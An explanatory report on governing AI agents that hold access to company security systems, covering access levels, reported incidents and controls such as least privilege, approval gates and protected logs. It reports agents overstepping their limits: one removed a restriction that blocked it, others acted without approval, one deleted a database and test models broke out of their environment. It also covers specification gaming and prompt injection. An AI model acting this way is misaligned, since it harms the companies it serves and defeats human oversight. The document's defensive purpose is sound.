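# AI agents with access to company security systems: governance, incident reporting and executive responsibility

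## How AI agents come to touch a company's security systems

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent given a goal such as "minimise downtime for this server" works out the steps, runs commands, reads the results and continues. The example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies say such a system needs other components besides the model, including tools, outside data, memory and privileges, which are permissions to act on other systems.

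Software companies now sell AI agents with privileges over security tooling, the systems that protect a company's computers and data. Other agents can gain access to these systems without anyone planning it. There are several kinds of security tooling, and each has settings that someone must choose.

| Kind of tooling | What it does | Example of a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity management | Controls who can sign in and what each account can reach | Staff must confirm each sign-in on a second device |
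| Endpoint protection | Watches laptops and servers for malicious programs | A list of folders that the scanner skips |
| Firewall | Allows or blocks network traffic | Only the finance network can reach the payroll database |
| Patching | Installs security updates | Servers restart within two days of an urgent update |
| Log analysis | Collects records of activity and raises alerts | Sign-in records stay on file for a year |

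Settings like these make up a company's security configuration. A security policy, in the ordinary sense, is a document that tells people what they must do. The document may require a second device at sign-in, but only the setting in the identity system stops someone from getting in with a password alone. Vendors also use the word "policy" for the rules their software enforces. In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, a Conditional Access policy is an enforced rule about who may sign in and how, unless it is set to report-only mode, in which Entra records what the rule would have done but blocks nobody. So when someone reports that an agent rewrote a security policy, it matters whether the agent edited a document, a rule in report-only mode or an enforced rule.

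### Four levels of access

Microsoft sells several agents for Entra and publishes what each may do, which makes them convenient examples.

The lowest level of access is read-only. The Identity Risk Management Agent, still in preview, can read sign-in and audit logs, user information and the system's own warnings about suspicious accounts, and Microsoft lists no permission for it to change anything. Read access still carries some risk, because anyone who hijacks the agent can see the same data.

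The next step is for an agent to propose a change. Microsoft's Access Review Agent gathers information on whether people still need the access they have, then saves a recommendation with its reasons. A human reviewer makes the final decision, which the system records under the reviewer's identity.

An agent at the level above makes changes itself. The Application Lifecycle Management Agent, also in preview, has a role that covers creating and disabling applications. Products do not always fit a single level, though. The Conditional Access Optimization Agent checks every 24 hours for users, applications and agents that no sign-in rule covers. By default it creates new rules on its own, but only in report-only mode, and Microsoft states that it changes existing rules only after an administrator explicitly approves. Customers can require approval for new rules as well. If they connect the agent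 to ServiceNow, a system for handling change requests, it files a request there and can make the change automatically once someone approves it.

The highest level is administering the tool, which means deciding who holds which role, which approvals apply and what the tool ignores. For the Conditional Access agent, administrators do much of this on a settings page that includes a box for plain-English instructions. One of Microsoft's sample instructions exempts a group of emergency accounts from any rule that requires a second sign-in factor. An agent seldom needs this level of access for its task, but it can still be given it. To get suggestions that draw on Intune, Microsoft's device-management product, a company must run the agent either with a pair of narrower roles or as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, which gives the agent almost unlimited power.

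The most important distinction for supervision is between proposing a change to a system and making one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit agents acting alone to narrow, preapproved, reversible steps.

### Three routes to that access

The most visible route is a product that a company buys for its security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for alerts and responds to them. These products appeal to companies because SOC teams cannot address over 40% of their alerts in a typical day, according to analysts at S&P Global (2026). CrowdStrike, a large seller of endpoint protection, added agent features to its Charlotte AI product in April 2025. Its technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, claimed then that Charlotte agreed with human analysts more than 98% of the time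 when sorting real attacks from false alarms. He still wanted people "as the guardrail" (Kell, 2025, *CrowdStrike's CTO says humans are still critical in battling cyberattacks*). CrowdStrike's current sales page, *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, describes Charlotte AI as acting "at machine speed". Customers can also build their own agents on the company's platform and bring in agents from other firms, within what CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* calls "bounded autonomy". These descriptions are marketing copy and do not establish how much freedom customers allow the agents. The S&P Global analysts expect human approval to remain the usual arrangement for some time, with full automation for repetitive, low-risk steps.

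Companies don't buy IT and coding agents to run security, but these agents can gain access to security systems through an engineer's account. When an engineer starts an agent under their own account, its commands carry the engineer's permissions. If the engineer can edit firewall rules, so can the agent, whatever task it was meant for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list "unintended role inheritance" among the ways an agent ends up with more access than it needs. They also describe the "confused deputy", in which a person with few permissions gets an agent with many permissions to do what that person could not do directly.

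Borrowed permissions also make the records confusing. Older installations of Microsoft's Conditional Access agent can run as a particular user, and Microsoft ties the audit log of the agent's actions to the account that enabled the agent. A reader of the log might see an administrator's name beside a step the administrator never took. New installations give the agent its own identity by default.

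It is harder to say how often inherited access causes trouble. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents often exceed their intended permissions, but Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey behind that finding. According to Zenity, the 445 respondents worked in IT and security and reported that engineering, operations and executive teams used agents daily.

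The remaining route is through personal assistants, which work from an employee's account across mail, calendar and files. The agencies give two examples of overly broad access, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it. The incident involved no company security system, but an agent taking a similar shortcut from an executive's account could approve an access request or send an instruction that staff would obey. The S&P Global analysts describe thousands of users testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent of this kind, in early 2026, often with few or no security controls.

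### When an agent can edit its own limits

If an agent in the sales department goes wrong, the company's security systems can still block some of the damage and record the rest. An agent that can edit security configuration may be able to change those systems, including the limits on itself and the records of what it did.

An agent set up for a routine job can end up with access to security records, as a scenario in the agencies' guide shows. In it, a company has an agent install updates and, for convenience, lets it write anywhere on the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch to all devices and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks who is asking. Investigators are left without firewall records.

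Another of the agencies' examples involves no attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they cause restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the goal as worded while defeating its purpose. The agencies made up both examples as illustrations.

Microsoft's Conditional Access agent is a milder, real example of the same circularity. It reviews sign-in rules for both human and agent accounts, and it now runs under an agent account by default. It can therefore draft rules for its own type of account, but these take effect only after an administrator approves them.

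"Never delete logs", typed into an agent's instructions, is a written policy. The model may misread it, or an attacker may hide text in an email that causes the model to ignore it. A deny list that another system enforces is much harder to bypass, and the agencies recommend having both. But an agent with administrator rights over the system that holds the deny list can remove the entry, so the agencies also want companies to prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs.

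### The people involved

The chief information security officer (CISO) runs the company's security and, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, is responsible for its "strategy, operations and risk outcomes". An executive sponsor is the senior executive who backs and funds an agent deployment and answers for its results. The risk owner is the named person with authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf. The board of directors oversees all of them and answers to shareholders.

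Companies divide these jobs in different ways. For its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), KPMG asked 204 US business leaders who is accountable for decisions that AI informs or carries out. Of these, 32% named the chief executive or executive committee, 34% another top executive, 14% the head of a business unit and 10% a central AI committee. None of these people has to start an agent personally. In Entra, for example, a Security Administrator can switch on the Conditional Access agent.

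### How common these agents are

KPMG, which sells audit, tax and advisory services, has the best recent figure for large companies. In the second quarter of 2026, 53% of its respondents, all from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, reported deploying AI agents, compared with 55% the quarter before. The 53% matches the sum of three groups: 29% spreading agents across several functions, 18% coordinating multiple agents, and 6% "developing/implementing" multi-agent systems. Some of the last group may have nothing in production yet. Deployment also differs widely by industry. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports 19% deployment in a separate sample of 100 leaders in asset management and private equity.

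Other researchers get lower numbers. A survey by Forrester, which sells research and advice, found that 24% of organisations had agents in production and 50% were running pilots (Forrester, *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026*). The survey dates from the last quarter of 2025, so the gap may partly reflect growth since then, as well as different samples and wording. Gartner (2026), which also sells research, surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Of these, 22% said their organisation had scaled AI of any kind across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

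The evidence is weaker for security operations, because much of it comes from vendors that sell to security operations centers (SOCs). Strike48, which sells agents for security teams, surveyed 100 security leaders and found that 36% had agents in production for at least one use. In the same survey, 84% agreed that agents should handle first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), from another vendor, Prophet Security, reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI of any kind, not only agents, in their SOC.

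The SANS Institute, which sells security training, ran two larger surveys that also measured AI broadly. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The rest use them individually, without consistent checks. Bromiley (2026), who works for Prophet Security, found in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 78% of practitioners use AI as part of their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Of those users, 27% described their deployment as mature and 7% described it as fully autonomous, so roughly one in twenty of all respondents had a fully autonomous deployment. The closest measure of agents that make changes is the 39% who use AI for automated incident response, which can include cutting a laptop off the network.

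Roughly half of the largest US companies say they have agents deployed somewhere, and perhaps a third of security teams have AI doing regular work. These figures do not distinguish agents that can change a security setting from those that only read logs. Some companies could not say how many they have of each. Forrester reports a start-up's account of a Fortune 500 customer that discovered more than 600 AI agents it had not known about. The account is a second-hand sales pitch, but Forrester's analysts noted that nobody in the room seemed surprised.

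## Reports of agents changing or weakening company security rules

The main public reports of an AI agent changing its own company's security rules come from a single keynote, which CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, gave on 24 March 2026 at RSAC, a large annual security industry conference in San Francisco. He described a company whose agent had rewritten its security policy, and another whose agents had gone further than anyone approved while working through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Neither company's name appears in the press coverage.

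In the programme entry, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), the organisers promised "three critical failures happening now". The third may be ClawHavoc, an attack in which criminals planted malicious add-ons in the public registry for OpenClaw. Kurtz described it in the same keynote, according to VentureBeat's *CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all shipped agentic SOC tools* (2026). However, the attackers were outsiders, and no agent is reported to have changed a company's rules.

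### Two accounts of one speech

VentureBeat (2026), a technology news site, gives the fuller account and also interviewed CrowdStrike's technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, at the conference. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), a roundup of the week's news dated 27 March, covers each case in about a sentence.

| | VentureBeat | SiliconANGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent changed the policy | A chief executive's, at a Fortune 50 company | An unnamed company's |
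| How the agent met the policy | It lacked permission to fix a problem | The company "fed" it the policy |
| What the agent did | Removed the restriction | Rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails |
| What happened in Slack | One of 100 agents changed some code after another reported a defect, with no human approval | An agent joined a channel and got around every security boundary |
| How the companies found out | By accident in the first case, after the fact in the second | Not mentioned |

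VentureBeat's coverage from the week of the conference already mentioned the chief executive and the Fortune 50 company (one of the fifty largest US companies by revenue), so these details were not added in later retellings. When VentureBeat told the story again in May, it used stronger language, calling the agent's action "catastrophic", but described no resulting harm.

The two versions of the policy case could describe the same event. A company might have loaded its security policy into an executive's agent, which then removed a rule that blocked it. The Slack versions are harder to reconcile. In SiliconANGLE's version, an agent defeated every boundary the company had. In VentureBeat's version, an agent posted a defect to Slack and "Agent 12" fixed the code, a change that may have been correct and may have had nothing to do with security.

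Neither outlet reports when the events took place, which agent products the companies used, how long the changed policy remained in effect or whether anyone suffered a loss. It is also unclear whether the chief executive's agent was a personal assistant running under the executive's own account. VentureBeat writes that the agent "wanted to fix a problem" but does not explain how anyone established this. In the same article, Zaitsev argues that security tools can observe what an agent did but cannot reliably determine its intent.

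The most important missing fact is whether "policy" meant a written document or an enforced setting, because a different safeguard failed in each case.

### Which safeguard failed

VentureBeat reports that the agent "lacked the permissions" it needed, yet every identity check passed and the action was authorised. These statements can both be true if the agent was not allowed to make the repair but was allowed to edit the rule that blocked it. In the same way, an employee might have no key to the server room but be able to edit the list of people who get one.

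If the rule was an enforced setting, the company had failed to apply least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. A chief executive has no routine reason to edit firewall or sign-in rules, and neither does an assistant working from the same account. Kayne McGladrey, who advises companies on identity risk, told VentureBeat that organisations are copying human users' accounts for their agents, which would carry over any excess access. Zaitsev proposes that an agent should never have more privileges than the person it acts for, but that would have done little here if the executive's account already had too many.

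Separation of duties would also have been missing. This rule prevents any single person or program from both making and approving a sensitive change, so someone else would have had to approve the agent's edit before it took effect. The identity checks probably worked as designed, since they are not designed to test whether a change is sensible. Matt Caulfield, who runs identity products at Cisco, told VentureBeat that companies need to control each action an agent takes as well as its access. Cisco sells a gateway for this purpose.

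If the policy was a document, an agent with ordinary editing rights to a shared folder could have rewritten it. The failure would have been in document control, because nobody had locked the approved version or required a second person to accept edits. Any harm would have come later, when staff followed the altered text or used it to configure systems.

The policy text may also have served as the agent's own instructions, as SiliconANGLE's word "fed" suggests. If so, the company relied on a written rule to restrain the agent, let the agent edit that rule, and had no enforced limit in place.

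The agent could also have exploited a software flaw to change a rule it had no right to touch, which would be a failure of the access controls themselves. This fits badly with VentureBeat's statement that the action was authorised. In VentureBeat's paraphrase of its interview with Zaitsev, he would detect a change like this by recording which file an agent modified and which program made the change. This is only weak evidence of what the agent changed, because a file could hold a document, an agent's instructions or the settings of a security product.

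The company found the change by accident. Either it had no working alert for policy edits or nobody acted on one. VentureBeat treats this as a gap in the market, reporting that no vendor sells a ready-made detector for agents that rewrite the rules governing them. If the policy was an enforced setting, a simpler alert might have been enough, one that reports every change to the rule, whoever makes it. The alert could still have misled people because, according to Zaitsev, most default logs do not distinguish an agent's activity from its owner's. A security analyst might have assumed that the chief executive intended the change, or hesitated to ask.

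According to VentureBeat, the Slack case lacked an approval gate, which holds an action until someone other than the requester allows it. VentureBeat blames the lack of a standard way for one agent to verify another's authority. Even without such a standard, a company could have stopped the unapproved fix by setting its code repository to refuse changes until a human reviewer accepts them. VentureBeat calls both cases "production incidents" but does not report whether Agent 12's change reached running software.

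### What CrowdStrike sells, and what it can see

CrowdStrike has a financial interest in companies worrying about their agents. On 23 March, the day before the keynote, CrowdStrike (2026) announced products that find AI agents on company devices, record what they do and help security teams contain them. In the keynote, Kurtz presented "AI detection and response" as the next product category after endpoint detection, the business that made CrowdStrike well known.

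*The Crash Test is Over* (Conference Intel, 2026), a machine-written review, calls the talk product positioning and says customers told Kurtz its anecdotes at Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets each January. If so, Kurtz was repeating conversations, not reporting the results of an investigation, and the events happened at least two months before the speech. Both points rest on an automated summary, which is weak evidence.

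CrowdStrike opened another product launch with a similar story in September. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, began a keynote by describing an unnamed Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000. He then introduced Falcon Guardian, a product for managing agents. The number came from CrowdStrike's own software, so this story has a clearer basis than the ones from March, but outsiders can't check it either.

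A security vendor is well placed to hear of real cases that never become public. Kurtz told financial analysts that CrowdStrike has nearly 100,000 business customers, including hundreds of the Fortune 500, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Is Positioned To Become ‘The World's AI Security Layer’*. CrowdStrike installs a sensor on their laptops and servers that captures commands, scripts, file activity and network connections. By March, the company had used it to count more than 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices.

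Customers have little to gain from publicity. A company that noticed an odd change, reversed it and lost nothing would reveal a weakness by reporting it, and in this case would also embarrass its chief executive. Such a case may only ever become public as a vendor's anecdote. The vendor can tell the story because the customer isn't named, but that also means no one else can confirm it.

### Meta's incident of March 2026

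The evidence is much better for an incident at Meta. Mann (2026) first reported it in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, an article for the technology news site The Information that drew on internal communications and an incident report.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent tool, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and the change let engineers into systems they were not authorised to see. They could access sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second-highest severity level, as Futurism and others reported.

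Meta confirmed the incident and played down its effects. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta also stressed that the agent made no technical changes itself and that the employee knew from a footer that the advice came from a bot. Meta told The Guardian (2026) that a human could also have given bad advice and that the internal alert showed how seriously it takes data protection. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the incident led to a security review.

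Someone could have seen data without "mishandling" it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Meta says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the access. How reassuring that is depends on how completely Meta logged activity in the exposed systems during those two hours, which the press reports do not cover.

Meta is right that a person made the change and that people give each other bad advice, but its defence doesn't mention that the agent had first posted its answer without the engineer's approval. If the engineer had read the answer first, someone might have caught the mistake. None of the reports mentions a second person checking the change before it took effect. There may also have been other causes, as Meta's internal report referred to further issues without specifying them, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security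 incident by acting without permission*.

The agent at Meta weakened the company's protections by giving advice that an employee with the necessary permissions carried out. It did not need any access to security tooling. When an agent only proposes changes, the protection depends on the judgement of the person who acts on the proposal, though companies often treat this arrangement as the safe option.

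Some retellings of the incident are less precise. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that leaves out the employee who made the change. A note in the same entry refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although The Information had described an in-house tool that resembled OpenClaw.

### Other reported cases

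Most of the other incidents at named companies involve failures other than changes to security rules. At PocketOS, a coding agent called Cursor deleted a database of car rental records but did not alter anyone's access rights. A commentator in Security Magazine wrote that Cursor had not hacked anything, because it already held keys that only a highly privileged user should have. Press reports have also linked AI coding tools to outages at Amazon, and several AI laboratories disclosed in mid-2026 that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts.

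A case somewhat like Kurtz's first story involved an unnamed British chief executive. On 22 February 2026, a criminal advertised control of the executive's computer for $25,000 on BreachForums, a site where hackers trade stolen data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security vendor Cato Networks, documented the listing, and Cato published the findings three days later. According to VentureBeat, the selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which had collected their company's production database and several access keys in unencrypted text files. The agent had weakened the company's security without changing any rules, by gathering its secrets in one place where a single break-in would expose them all.

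### How strong the evidence is

Only the Meta case has both company confirmation and leaked documents. Meta had no reason to admit to an incident that never occurred, so its confirmation is strong evidence that the incident happened. Its statements about the lack of harm deserve more caution because they serve its interests. The account of the agent's unapproved post comes from the internal documents, which The Information reported having seen. Many outlets covered the story, but much of their coverage repeats that report and adds little independent support for the sequence of events.

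The British case comes next. It has a date, and a named researcher wrote it up, but the description of what the assistant held came from a criminal trying to make a sale.

Kurtz's two cases are second-hand accounts from an executive with products to sell. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE covered the same speech, so where they agree, they confirm only what Kurtz told the audience. The policy case is stronger because the two outlets' versions could describe the same event, while their versions of the Slack case disagree about what the agents did.

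In the best-documented case, a person changed the setting on an agent's advice. The company where an agent reportedly removed a restriction by itself has not publicly confirmed the claim.

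## Limits on what an agent may change, and who approves a change

### Whether agents should have this access

Official advice is more cautious than the products on sale. In a May 2026 guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few changes to a firewall or a sign-in rule would count as low-risk. The agencies also say that agents should never have broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

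The agencies give several reasons. An agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, so an attacker can redirect it with an instruction hidden in an email. Attackers can also hide instructions in any tool or data source connected to the agent. Tests are less reassuring than for ordinary software, because some agents behave differently when evaluated and small changes in wording can alter the results. Errors can also spread when one agent accepts another's mistake as fact. Until tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

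Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sounded more hopeful. It said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, helping them respond to increasingly sophisticated attacks. It was commenting on an OpenAI test in which models running without their usual safeguards exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The directorate saw the test as a sign of how capable agents are becoming and a reason to limit them. It advised companies to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy and privileges later.

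The two positions are compatible if "low-risk" describes the tasks a company gives agents first. The May guide recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, which would make little sense if agents were always limited to low-risk tasks. But the guide doesn't say how to decide when that limit can be lifted. On a cautious reading, agents may for now study security settings and propose changes, while people decide whether to make them.

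Three security software vendors reply that companies can't always wait for a person. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average "breakout time" fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* defines breakout time as how long an attacker takes to move from one compromised machine to another. In one break-in, attackers began copying data out within four minutes. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* argues that a response that depends on human analysts isn't viable at these speeds, and Ivanti wants agents to go from detection to action without pausing for manual approval at every step. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that defenders face a "potential breach every 30 seconds", which treats the fastest case as if it were typical.

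Even if the figures are exact, they justify letting an agent make only some kinds of change without approval. Speed matters when a company has to contain an attack, for instance by cutting a laptop off the network or suspending an account. It matters much less for changes that weaken protection, such as a new exclusion from virus scanning, which can wait longer than 27 seconds. An agent that isolates the wrong server might stop a factory, but the company would notice quickly and could reconnect the server. A weakened setting can go unnoticed for months. A company can therefore let an agent contain certain attacks by itself, for a limited time, and still require a person's approval for anything that loosens a security setting.

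### Measuring what an agent could still do

How strict an agent's limits need to be depends on how much harm it could still do under them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security executives from a company that sells agents, defines three measures. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, change or contact. Its blast radius is the harm it could still do with all enforced limits in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious action it can complete before someone else has to make a decision.

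The agencies' fictional patching agent, which deleted firewall logs at a malicious insider's request, does badly on all three. It could write to any file on the company's devices, no enforced limit reduced the harm it could do, and it could delete the logs without separate approval. If the company had held every log deletion for approval, the agent's reachable surface would have been the same, but the most serious action it could have taken involving logs would have been to request their deletion.

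Requiring approval for a single action can also give a false sense of security. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send sensitive data in a reply on its own, but it has already read the data and might disclose it through another permitted route. Written instructions to the agent don't reduce the blast radius by this definition, because nothing enforces them.

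### Knowing which agent is acting

A company can't limit agents it doesn't know about, so the safeguards begin with an inventory. OpenAI recommends recording each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to deny access to any agent or key that is not in the inventory, and to compare the inventory regularly with the agents actually running. CrowdStrike says one customer had approved 300 agents and found 18,000.

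An inventory would have shown the problem with the patching agent before anyone exploited it. The agent's entry would have listed its purpose as "installs updates" and its access as "writes to any file", and a reviewer could have asked why it needed that much access. In the agencies' uptime example, a named owner would have had to define success and might have required the server to stay patched as well as running.

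Each agent also needs its own identity, separate from any employee's account and from other agents. The agencies recommend giving each one its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The company can then revoke one agent's access without locking out a person, and tell the agent's actions from its user's. The system should still record who asked for the work. In the firewall-log example, a check on the agent alone would have allowed the deletion, but a check on both the agent and the requester could have refused it because the insider was outside the privileged IT group.

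The next safeguard is a short-lived credential tied to a task. In OpenAI's description, a request for work creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential, which is valid only briefly and only for a particular system and action. With such credentials, the patching agent could install tonight's update but not delete logs, and the uptime agent could restart a stalled service but not switch off updates.

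OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the text the model works from, so that no one can trick the model into revealing them. If someone steals a credential anyway, expiry limits how long they can use it but doesn't stop them immediately. Ending a task does not necessarily cancel credentials that other systems have already accepted, so the company may have to revoke them separately.

Microsoft's Conditional Access agent, which reviews sign-in rules, is an example of an agent with narrow permissions. *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven permissions for the agent's identity. Ten only allow reading, and the other lets the agent create rules, apparently in report-only mode. None lets it edit or delete an existing rule.

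### Why a valid credential does not show that an action was authorised

A credential shows who is calling and which systems will accept the call, but not whether anyone wanted the action. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier is approved, the amount is under the limit and the payment system accepts the agent's credential. But renewing the contract creates a new legal commitment that nobody asked the agent to make.

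An employee would probably recognise that a renewal is a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because no rule covers renewals. An agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead. The same reasoning could lead an agent to change a security rule that blocks its work. In a story told by CrowdStrike's George Kurtz, a chief executive's agent reportedly did this, and every identity check passed.

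Permission can also go out of date. Some systems check it once, when the agent starts, and rely on the stored result. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on used by a customer-support agent. The agent keeps using its old permission and can reach account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The agencies recommend checking every request when it arrives against a central service that holds the current rules.

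The system being changed should also enforce its own limits. An agent may reach a firewall in several ways, such as through a purpose-built connector, a command line or a script it has written. A limit in the firewall's management system covers all of these routes, while one in the connector covers only that route. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent reads a file containing instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent might follow them, but the code repository blocks the change, so it remains only a proposal.

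For the uptime agent, the equivalent is a patching system in which no one can postpone urgent updates beyond a fixed limit. The agent can still look for other ways to avoid restarts. For the patching agent, the equivalent is a log store from which agents can't delete anything.

Companies can also use a second AI model to check whether a proposed action looks suspicious. OpenAI calls such checks advisory and says they should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically. Enforced limits can also fail. The models that reached Hugging Face got out partly through a flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, which supports the agencies' advice to use several overlapping layers of protection.

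### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would forbid agents to change their own permissions, or to pass their powers to other agents without an expiry date and a record of who granted what. The ban on changing permissions has to cover indirect routes to be effective, because an agent that can add accounts to a group, create a new account or edit the list of approvers can widen its own powers without directly editing its own permissions.

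Intune, Microsoft's device-management product, lets companies require a second administrator's approval for changes to roles and to the approval rules themselves. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* warns that a company that requires approval for role changes too early can lock itself out of finishing the set-up. If that happens, Microsoft advises deleting the rule that covers roles, waiting a few minutes and starting again. Administrators may need to be able to delete the rule, but doing so also bypasses the approval, so no agent should have that ability.

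The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete log or audit records until a person has reviewed it. The systems an agent touches, or a separate collector, can record its activity so that the agent doesn't need write access. These controls would have prevented the deletion in the firewall-log example. They would not have stopped the uptime agent from disabling updates, but investigators would still have had a record of the change. A company should treat changes to settings that turn off logging or shorten how long records are kept the same way it treats deletion, since they can have the same effect.

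### Approval by another person

Some changes are too risky for an agent to make alone, even when it has good reason to propose them. A company needs an approval gate for these changes, which puts separation of duties into practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest sorting actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is and whether it could be reversed. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

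Approval requirements like this exist for human administrators too. On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack on Stryker, a US medical technology company, affected its Microsoft systems. A week later the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), warned of attacks that misuse legitimate device-management software and urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive changes, such as wiping devices. The alert does not mention AI, but an agent with too much access poses a similar problem to an attacker with a stolen administrator account, since both can send valid commands that the company does not want.

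When an administrator changes a protected setting in Intune, they can enter a justification, and Intune holds the change for a member of a designated group to approve or reject. Administrators, including those with the most powerful roles, can't approve their own requests, even if they belong to that group. After approval, the requester has to complete the change. Requests expire if nobody processes them within three days. Intune's audit log records each step.

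Intune's approval gate has two weaknesses. Microsoft states that Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so an agent's urgent request could go unread. The gate also checks only that the two accounts are different, even if the same person controls both. If an administrator uses two accounts, or approves from one account a request that an agent made under the other, the company has two approvals on record but only one independent judgement.

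A useful approval also depends on what the approver sees. OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect and the exact system it would change, because reviewers learn little from a familiar product name. The approved change must also be the one that takes effect. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system that saves an exact copy of each request held for approval and resumes from that copy after approval, so an agent can't alter the details in between.

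Approval by a second AI agent is fast, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that it gives weaker protection than approval by a second person. Approval by two parties works because the second brings different knowledge and tends to make different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same malicious text may mislead both. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad change in ten. Two reviewers with unrelated mistakes would both miss about one in a hundred, but two agents with the same blind spots could still both miss one in ten.

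Some authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, and they disclose that their recommendations could help those businesses. The argument about shared mistakes still holds, but it also applies to people, since two engineers from the same team may share a wrong assumption.

The agencies are more relaxed about agents as reviewers, and would let several agents approve actions of moderate risk, adding human approval when the stakes are high. A reasonable compromise is to let a second agent reject a proposal or pass it to a person, but not approve it, because a wrong approval may weaken the company's defences, which is worse than the delay from a wrong rejection. Microsoft's Change Review Agent, a preview feature of Intune, takes a similar approach. According to Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent*, it assesses approval requests for scripts that would run on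 Windows devices and recommends a decision, but administrators make the decision. If they always follow the recommendation, though, the agent has become the approver in practice.

### Reversing a change

The final safeguard is a tested way to undo an agent's changes. The company needs to keep a copy of the previous settings and rehearse restoring them. A person or system other than the agent should also have permission to restore them. The restoration shouldn't depend on a system the change may have broken. For example, a new firewall rule could cut administrators off from the firewall they need to correct.

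When Microsoft's Conditional Access agent proposes a new sign-in rule for all users, it can also plan to introduce the rule in five phases, from small, low-risk groups to larger ones. An administrator reviews the plan and starts the rollout. If the rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, the rollout stops and the rule returns to report-only mode, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*.

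This protects against rules that are too strict. A rule that is too lax blocks nobody, so it would pass all five phases without triggering the 10% limit. Changes that loosen protection need a different trigger, such as an expiry date or an alert about suspicious activity in the newly exposed area.

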